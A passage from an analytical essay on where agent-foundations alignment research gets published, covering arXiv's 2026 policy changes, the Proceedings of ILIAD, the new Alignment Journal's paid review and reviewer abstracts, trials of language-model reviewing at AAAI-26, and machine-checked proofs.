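Editors also choose what they publish, so a difference in citations between two papers may not be due to the venue. If *Cheating Death in Damascus* had more citations than the rejected long paper on functional decision theory, the journal might have brought it readers, but so might its use of a puzzle that philosophers already knew. If the rejected paper had more, this might be because it presented the theory in full and one of its authors was famous.

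Citation counts can also understate the influence of forum posts, because an index that omits LessWrong omits the citations made there. A post could influence fifty others on the site and still have a count of zero, so a low count may reflect where the post's readers publish.

A better test would compare citations to the same paper before and after its refereed version appeared. Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, for example, was on arXiv for more than three years before a journal published it under a new title. The comparison would still have to account for the title change and for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper ages.

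### What arXiv adds to a forum post

An author who turns a forum post into an arXiv paper gets an identifier for it and puts it where researchers outside the forum already look. arXiv's moderators can reject a paper they consider unoriginal or insignificant, but they do not give feedback on submissions.

Many forum posts could not go on arXiv as they stand. arXiv asks for complete final drafts, and its *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short works among the submissions it typically rejects. Research agendas, untested conjectures and some of the brief technical reports that MIRI issued in 2013 could easily fall into these groups. arXiv also discourages lecture notes that teach standard material, so it might decline a beginner's guide to infra-Bayesianism even if readers found it useful.

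arXiv does allow a limited form of public criticism. A researcher may submit a short comment on someone else's paper, and the original authors may submit a reply. Each critic can make only one such comment on a paper, and any further exchange has to take the form of revisions to the comment and the reply. With rare exceptions, the paper under discussion must itself be on arXiv. A short objection to a theorem that exists only on LessWrong would therefore usually have to stay on LessWrong.

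Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month, a measure it calls a stopgap. Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can write. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier.

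The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading. The Russian news site The Insider reported that rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have to spend time on them too. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week, which applies only after a paper's fifth version.

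Few agent foundations researchers would reach the present limit of two papers a month per person. MIRI as a whole produced twelve papers in the busiest year on its list. But MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 forum posts in 2015, and uploading that many papers in a year would take at least six people under the limit, so authors who share each step as they reach it still need a forum.

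### Getting onto arXiv without a university

Until January 2026, someone submitting to arXiv for the first time needed only an email address from a recognized academic or research institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change was meant to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

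According to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author in mathematics may get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. An independent researcher who has never published on arXiv meets neither condition and has to find someone willing to vouch for them.

arXiv tells newcomers to choose an endorser who knows them personally and understands their subject, and suggests that students ask their supervisors. An independent researcher may have to write to strangers. Monperrus, who receives many such requests, has set up three checks that people must pass before he will endorse them, beginning with a verified LinkedIn profile. Endorsers do not have to confirm that the paper is correct, so an endorsement shows only that someone considers the author a genuine researcher and the paper suitable for the section.

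Finding an arXiv endorser is easier for a researcher who already knows people in the field. Scott Garrabrant's former colleagues can probably find one in an afternoon, while a newcomer who has posted two good proofs on LessWrong may not know whom to ask. The number of possible endorsers also depends on how much the field publishes. arXiv has required endorsers to have written several papers in the area that were submitted between three months and five years earlier. The last agent foundations papers on MIRI's list date from September 2021, so they would no longer help their authors qualify.

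Since 2025, arXiv has also required surveys and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before it will post them. In its announcement, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, arXiv complained that many of the surveys it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Submitting a paper under another subject may not avoid the rule, because moderators can move it to the section where they think it belongs.

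Universities can reduce the effect of this rule on their own staff. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors an immediate DOI for papers that arXiv now declines. Independent authors can use a public repository that issues DOIs to anyone, but their papers would not appear in arXiv's listings, where other researchers might find them.

The penalty for unchecked AI-generated text could also have lasting effects. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X in May 2026. 404 Media reported that it applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a language model's output. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's instructions left in the text. arXiv's moderation policy makes every named author fully responsible for the whole paper, so one careless co-author could expose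 all of them to the penalty.

Dietterich said that after the one-year ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reported the penalty and doubts about whether arXiv could enforce it. A professor who regularly publishes in journals could meet the condition. Someone who publishes only preprints and posts would in practice lose access to arXiv until a journal or conference accepted their work.

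### The argument over academic norms

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, thinks alignment researchers should do more to meet academic standards. In an online discussion with others in the field, he argued that many of them write mediocre posts when they could aim for greater clarity. Once a post is clear enough, he said, turning it into a formal paper takes much less work.

Some researchers would rather spend that time working on the problem itself. Manheim answered that people can easily convince themselves they are making progress when referees would quickly show that someone had already done the work or that the argument was incomplete. MIRI's paper on delayed feedback gives him some support, because a closely related result had gone unnoticed until an outside reviewer pointed it out.

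Manheim also thought that, besides catching mistakes, preparing a paper for review forced him to think more clearly and gave people outside the effective altruism community something they could build on. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on AI risk. Two readers who described themselves as outsiders agreed with Manheim. One complained about forum posts on "semiotic physics", which applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models. The reader said the authors wrote as though nobody had tried this before and seemed to have no intention of showing their work to specialists.

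The case for skipping papers is mostly about the time and effort they take. Manheim accepted that formal publication takes a lot of extra work, and that he might be underestimating how hard it is to learn. MIRI had already complained about the time its papers took. If an author has three promising ideas and expects two to fail, writing all three up as papers would waste most of the effort, and short posts are a better way to find out which idea will survive.

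This is a good reason to delay a paper, but not to leave a successful result as a post for years. Manheim's compromise was to start with arXiv, where authors get many of the benefits without having to satisfy referees. They can also submit to a journal, read the reports and then decide whether the revisions are worth making. This still uses referees' time, and journals would have reason to object if many authors withdrew after getting free advice.

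### Jobs, grants and doctoral students

Manheim argued that researchers who never write for peer review do not learn how, and so cannot move to academic venues later. arXiv's new endorsement rule makes a late start even harder. In mathematics, arXiv may automatically endorse a researcher who has claimed a co-written paper and has an institutional email address. Someone with ten years of forum posts but no arXiv papers has to find an endorser.

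Specialized organizations can judge people by their posts because their staff understand the subject. Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat all joined Resolution's new agent foundations team after years of publishing much of their work on forums. But they were already among the best-known people in the field, so their experience is a poor guide for someone just starting out. A university department hiring in logic or machine learning would probably have nobody who knew how much weight to give a well-received LessWrong post.

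Doctoral students have less freedom to choose where they publish, because they must satisfy examiners and, if they want academic jobs, compete with people who have refereed papers. Kosoy's master's thesis shows that work that began on LessWrong can count toward a degree when the author connects it to an established literature. A student whose main contribution is a new definition, without a theorem that specialists already want, will find this harder.

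Grantmakers vary more in how well they can judge research. Open Philanthropy could pay experts to read MIRI's results, published or not, but most donors cannot. Riedel and Deibel created their database partly to help such donors, and asked organizations to release machine-readable publication lists. Donors can use these lists to see how much an organization has produced, but not whether the work is any good. A donor who only counts entries will favor groups that divide their results into many small papers, one of the habits that arXiv's moderators now complain about.

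## Can a new venue combine fast discussion with refereeing?

Two recent projects have tried to create a dedicated refereed venue for theoretical alignment research. The Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) took more than eight months to publish nine papers from a conference. The Alignment Journal had only begun to invite submissions by early September 2026, so it is too soon to know whether it will be fast. The journal's most distinctive feature, a public summary of each paper by one of the paper's referees, has produced useful results in a small trial. Language models can already find many technical errors cheaply, but they are weaker at judging whether research matters.

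### The 2021 proposal and its critics

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued for a new venue in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021). He gave *Logical Induction* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* as examples of work that conferences were unlikely to want. He wrote that Alignment Forum posts rarely got feedback as deep as a referee's report, and that the best criticism appeared in private Google documents. Newcomers without contacts could not get this criticism, and readers could not see it.

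Shimi wanted an editor from each large alignment group, at least one reviewer from a different part of the field, and published reviews. Nobody would be anonymous, because he thought anonymity was impossible in a small field. By the end of his doctorate, he could identify most of the referees who knew enough to examine his papers closely.

Several commenters thought a new journal would do more harm than good. One argued that a journal's main job is to certify quality, which it can do only if people already respect it. Another had heard safety researchers dismiss papers because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. The first commenter said it would be time to start a journal when most of these conditions held:

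- Researchers publish three to ten times as many AI safety papers a year as researchers in causal inference did in 2021.
- About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who care strongly about alignment want to be editors, along with about three highly cited professors who mostly do.
- More than 20 excellent papers a year fail to get into leading AI venues. The commenter's estimate for 2021 was about two.
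- There is more than a 20% chance that someone else will start a worse journal within three years.

The commenter expected the balance to change in one and a half to three years, but it took five years for a journal to start inviting papers. The second condition looks closer to being met, since the Alignment Journal's senior editors include professors at MIT and Stanford. The third is hard to check because many venues keep their rejections private.

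Another critic feared that a specialist journal would isolate alignment researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their careers. If someone started one anyway, this critic preferred an *overlay journal*, whose editors review papers that are already on arXiv. Shimi liked the idea because it might not need a full-time administrator. He also pointed out that computer scientists get most of their credit from conferences, so a journal could accept extended versions of conference papers and authors would still get the conference credit.

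Other commenters questioned whether refereeing produces good feedback. One said the most valuable comments are suggestions to combine an idea with someone else's, which referees seldom make. A physicist recalled that the only useful thing referees had ever done was find a typo in an equation. The physicist later became more hopeful, partly because a personal request for a review would give the reviewer more reason to make an effort than an open invitation to comment would.

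*Idea*, an earlier proposal for an open-access AI safety journal, listed as one reason against starting it that someone could get most of the benefit with less effort by regularly publishing a reviewed list of preprints. Shimi did not want to run a journal himself, and suggested a system in which Alignment Forum users would earn reviews of their own posts by reviewing other people's. The forum later ran similar review experiments without this exchange.

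### The first two issues of the Proceedings of ILIAD

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first one, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organizers decided to publish a refereed collection of papers from it. They had been unsure whether enough people would submit, but enough did, and the editors were satisfied with the overall quality.

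The reviewing went less well. The editors of the Proceedings of ILIAD randomly assigned two papers to each person who had submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Random assignment lost an important advantage of forums, where readers choose what interests them, and of journals, where editors look for experts. The editors also admitted that they lacked experience, had other priorities and found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They called the delay of more than eight months "silly" and said it should be two months at most. NeurIPS, which handles thousands of papers, took about four months to reach its decisions in 2021.

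For the second issue, linked to the August 2025 conference ODYSSEY, the editors aimed to finish reviews within two months. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether positive or negative. They planned to post submissions publicly during review and accept unsolicited reports from anyone. Authors could still publish the same work elsewhere.

They also introduced the *reviewer abstract*. One referee writes it after the discussion with the author and receives an extra $100. It describes for potential readers what the paper contributes, who might find it interesting and what its limitations are. The instructions call for 150 to 500 words and discourage overall verdicts. A referee who thinks something is weak should describe the problem so that readers can judge for themselves.

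Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues reported in April, in *An Alignment Journal* (2026), that referees sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. This may be because the payments did not depend on speed, but the conference deadline may also explain the difference. Each paper cost about $850, which covered an average of two and a half reviews at $300 each and the reviewer abstract. Riedel and colleagues had expected referees and authors to argue over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. They had not yet paid the referees or asked for their opinions of the scheme. They also did not give an average review time, so it is unclear whether the second issue met its two-month target.

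One of the three reviewer abstracts they published as examples covers Abram Demski's paper *Communication & Trust*. Demski asks whether an agent that follows updateless decision theory would ever want to rewrite itself to follow a different theory. The question is only interesting if the agent's problems are fair. If someone fined every agent that used updateless decision theory, the agent would have a reason to switch even if the theory made excellent decisions. Demski therefore proposes conditions that a fair problem must meet, and proves that in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which having this trust is enough to make it justified.

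Daniel Herrmann, who wrote and signed the reviewer abstract, suggested that the definition of fairness was more important than the theorems. He warned that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic" and that the results rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognize one another and coordinate. He also noted that Demski's way of telling copies apart suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits the framework's usefulness for choosing between them.

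This is more informative than an acceptance decision or a vote total. A decision theorist can learn from it which parts of the paper to question, and someone looking for difficult mathematics may decide to skip the paper. But Riedel and colleagues chose the three examples to show the value of the format, so they may be better than average.

### How the Alignment Journal plans to review papers

Jess Riedel, a physicist who also helped compile the 2020 bibliography of AI safety research, runs the new journal's operations with Dan MacKinlay. In the plans that the Alignment Journal has published, a paper goes through these steps:

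1. The author posts a preprint under their own name on arXiv or one of four other repositories, then submits it. The journal makes exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate repository does not accept.
2. A senior editor takes charge of the paper and usually recruits an *action editor* to lead the review. The editors can reject it immediately if it clearly fails the journal's criteria.
3. The journal lists the remaining papers on its homepage, and researchers can volunteer to review one. The editors choose among the volunteers and people they have found themselves. They will usually invite no more than one reviewer whom the author suggested.
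4. The reviewers write anonymous reports and discuss the paper privately with the author.
5. The editors decide whether to accept it. The full board of senior editors hears any appeal.
6. If they accept it, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract. The author can ask for changes and may withdraw the paper if the two sides cannot agree.
7. The journal publishes the paper with both abstracts and, unless there is a reason not to, the reviewers' names.

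The journal comes closest to combining a forum with refereeing in its private discussion. Authors and reviewers will be able to reply to each other without waiting for an editor to approve each round, and the editor will end the discussion when it stops being useful. Reviewers may also ask the author to clear up a misunderstanding before writing a long report based on it.

Riedel and colleagues keep the discussion confidential so that reviewers will be frank. They concede that a reviewer could unfairly block a good paper without outsiders learning who did it. Authors have less protection, because the journal lists papers under review and readers can work out which ones it didn't publish.

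The journal initially proposes to pay a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, double that total for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review of the same paper, two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The journal expects to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for an average paper and says it will change or abandon the payments if they have bad effects.

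The page rate excludes appendices, which is a problem for agent foundations because many authors put their proofs there. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper has about 13 pages of results and roughly 70 other pages, most of them proofs. If the journal treated those other pages as appendices, a reviewer would earn $360 for a standard review before any bonus, however many proofs they checked. The journal says it may count pages differently for papers with long appendices, and it probably should.

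The Alignment Journal will judge papers by three criteria. *Correctness* means the claims deserve belief and important caveats are prominent. *Insight* means the paper improves people's understanding of intelligent systems, though its findings need not be entirely new. *Value* means the paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

These criteria partly address Nate Soares's complaint that academic venues have no place for work that makes people less confused. A good definition could count as an insight even if it seems obvious afterward, though reviewers would have to recognize that it was hard to find.

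The journal lists agent foundations among the subjects it especially welcomes. It also asks for more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and failed attempts at formalization if the author can explain the failure. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood's counterexample to a theorem about natural latents might qualify if someone developed it into a paper. Such results have usually appeared on forums.

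A board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. Its members include Vanessa Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, funded the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. NTT Research, where Riedel works, contributes in kind.

When the journal announced its board, it was accepting papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. In the first week of October, it was still unclear whether submissions had opened. The announcement mentioned no published papers, and there is no known record of how long the journal's reviews take. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission but does not expect to do so at first. Meeting that target would require many reviewers to finish early,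 since they have four weeks for their first reports alone.

### Whether outside experts will take part

The journal could end up paying people who already comment on LessWrong to write longer comments. Their criticism would be more thorough, but they would still share blind spots with the authors.

Letting people volunteer as reviewers may make this worse, because researchers who already follow the Alignment Forum are the most likely to hear about a submission and find it interesting. Riedel and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers will differ from other reviewers, but think the bias is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers. The editors can also turn volunteers down.

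Payment may help attract outsiders. A professor who doubts that the journal will last may still spend two days reviewing a paper for $1,000. But some people can't accept the money, including many government researchers and some foreign students. The journal plans to let them donate it to charity, which it admits is a much weaker incentive.

The Alignment Journal is also trying to improve how editors find reviewers. Many existing programs match papers to reviewers using keywords and citations. If two groups study the same idea under different names and never cite each other, these programs may treat their work as unrelated. The journal is developing a search based on language models that could recognize the connection. It might have helped an editor find a specialist in imprecise probability to review Kosoy's early drafts on infra-Bayesianism. So far, the journal has only a few encouraging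 anecdotes as evidence that the search works.

The editors come from several communities. Hadfield-Menell, Van Roy and Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, know many people who have never posted on LessWrong. Kosoy is well placed to find reviewers for agent foundations, but she is also one of the field's main authors. The advisory board includes Vincent Conitzer, who has written a paper with Demski, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, where Demski and Scott Garrabrant now work. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but these connections show how hard it will be to find people who understand the work and have no personal stake in it. In April the journal had not yet settled its policy on conflicts of interest.

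The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its reviews. The most useful figure would be the share of reviewers who had no previous connection with the author's research community.

### The cost of giving up other journals

The Alignment Journal is archival, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. Riedel and colleagues expect this to earn the journal more respect and to give readers one definitive version to cite. They also recognize that researchers may not want to risk a good paper on a new journal, and that authors must accept the restriction to get its reviews.

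Submitting to a new journal is riskiest for people who need academic jobs. A doctoral student with a theorem that COLT might accept would usually do better to send it there, because hiring committees already know COLT. The journal will assign each paper a DOI, but that doesn't make up for its lack of reputation. An independent researcher whose work would otherwise remain a forum post gives up much less by submitting to the journal.

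This could affect which papers the journal receives. If authors send their most conventional results to established venues, the journal will get more of the work that those venues handle badly. It is meant to publish such work, but it will have to build its reputation on papers that are unusually hard to judge.

Authors may submit a paper that extends earlier conference or workshop work if it adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Restoring proofs omitted from the conference version is not enough, so a version of *Logical Induction* that added only the missing proofs to the short TARK paper would be ineligible, even though those proofs may never have been refereed.

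The Proceedings of ILIAD placed no such restriction on authors. The Alignment Journal could have kept that policy until people trusted the journal, though it would have looked more like a workshop. If few good papers arrive in its first year, the archival rule will be one of the first things to reconsider.

### Papers that are mostly philosophy

A LessWrong user asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy, including ideas that are not yet clear even to their author. Riedel replied that it was risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective standards, because even a slight impression of "softness" could hurt it early on. Some philosophy, such as formal logic, has fairly objective standards, but Riedel did not think the user meant that kind.

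Riedel also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. One possible solution was separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers, though this would be hard to get right at the start. Riedel asked for a list of good philosophical papers that could serve as models, and said the journal could review a subject only if it had a capable editor for it.

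The journal has since announced a scope that is a compromise. It includes moral philosophy and allows conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". The journal will normally reject research agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Elliott Thornley's argument about coherence theorems would probably be precise enough, because a critic could refute it by producing a theorem of the kind he says does not exist. An author who is still working out what "agency" means might not have anything precise enough to submit.

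This limit is reasonable, but it excludes a stage of research that agent foundations depends on. Garrabrant and others needed years of rough posts and conversations to find the right question about logical uncertainty. Forums will still have to host that early work.

A paper that compares existing definitions might be easier to referee. When someone suggested a survey of what different fields mean by "agent", the editors of the Proceedings of ILIAD said they would love to see one. They were also willing to review unusual work imperfectly if no other venue would review it, since readers could learn from the reviewer abstract how unsure the referees were.

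### Reviews by language models

The most extensive test of language models as reviewers took place at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of its 22,977 fully reviewed submissions received one clearly labeled AI review, which gave no score or recommendation to accept or reject. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 a paper. The Alignment Journal summarized the results while planning its own use of AI.

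In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did worse at keeping minor issues in proportion and made more technical mistakes of their own. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

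About 47% of reviewers said the AI caught problems that people would have struggled to find, and 49% said it missed things that people would have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions from people who chose to answer a survey, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Many respondents found the reviews useful, but the survey doesn't show how many real errors the AI missed.

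In a more controlled test, the organizers used a language model to create 783 altered versions of 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference, each version with one planted error. Their multi-stage review system found the error about 21 percentage points more often than a single request to a language model did. But errors planted by a language model may be easier to notice than a careful mathematician's accidental ones.

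None of these experiments was about agent foundations. AAAI papers cover AI in general, and many contain no long proofs. A language model might still have found the gaps in MIRI's paper on delayed feedback, or the related work the paper missed. It would be less likely to explain why the algorithm matters.

Agreement with human experts is harder to interpret. The Unjournal publishes expert evaluations of research, and had more than 55 sets of them when *Just Ask the Model* described its work with language models. According to the Alignment Journal, preliminary comparisons on a few dozen papers found that the best models' ratings matched experts' ratings about as well as the experts' matched one another's. Human reviewers often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is not a demanding standard.

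The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use language models freely, but reviewers must disclose their use and remain responsible for what they write. The journal also hopes to give editors an automated report on each new submission, pointing to specific errors they can check. Reviewers may receive a more detailed AI report, costing about $30 to $50, but only after they submit their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

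The journal is also interested in a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu to use AI as an arbitrator. They suggest that following an argument between an author and a reviewer takes less ability than reviewing the paper from scratch. The journal thinks the approach is more promising for factual disputes than for arguments about importance, which often depend on experience that people find hard to put into words.

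The earlier cases support that distinction. An arbitrator could have cleared up the outside reviewer's confusion about MIRI's coin example, but could not have settled Wolfgang Schwarz's dispute with the defenders of functional decision theory, which was about what makes a choice rational.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from its assumptions and the rules of logic. One example is HOL, which Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used in 2015. The author has to write the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, which is much more work than writing an ordinary proof, but the program's check is far more reliable than one by a referee or a language model.

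A proof assistant treats a step as unproven until the author justifies it, so it would have exposed the gaps in MIRI's proof about delayed feedback. It also would not have accepted the false theorem about natural latents.

But a proof assistant accepts whatever definitions the author gives it. It would accept the proof that leads an agent to take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill, because that proof is valid. The mistake is using ordinary logical implication to represent what would happen if the agent acted differently.

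A change in definition can also change what a theorem means without anyone noticing. A proof assistant could verify both MIRI's claim about regret in the coin example and the outside reviewer's opposite claim, since each is true under its own definition of regret. Someone still has to decide which definition describes good forecasting and check that the formal version matches the paper's English.

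The Alignment Journal plans to automate mainly with language models, and it does not list machine-checked proofs among its requirements. Requiring them would exclude many authors, but the journal could encourage them for long technical appendices. A referee who didn't have to check seventy pages of algebra would have more time to examine the definitions, as Herrmann did with Demski's account of fairness.
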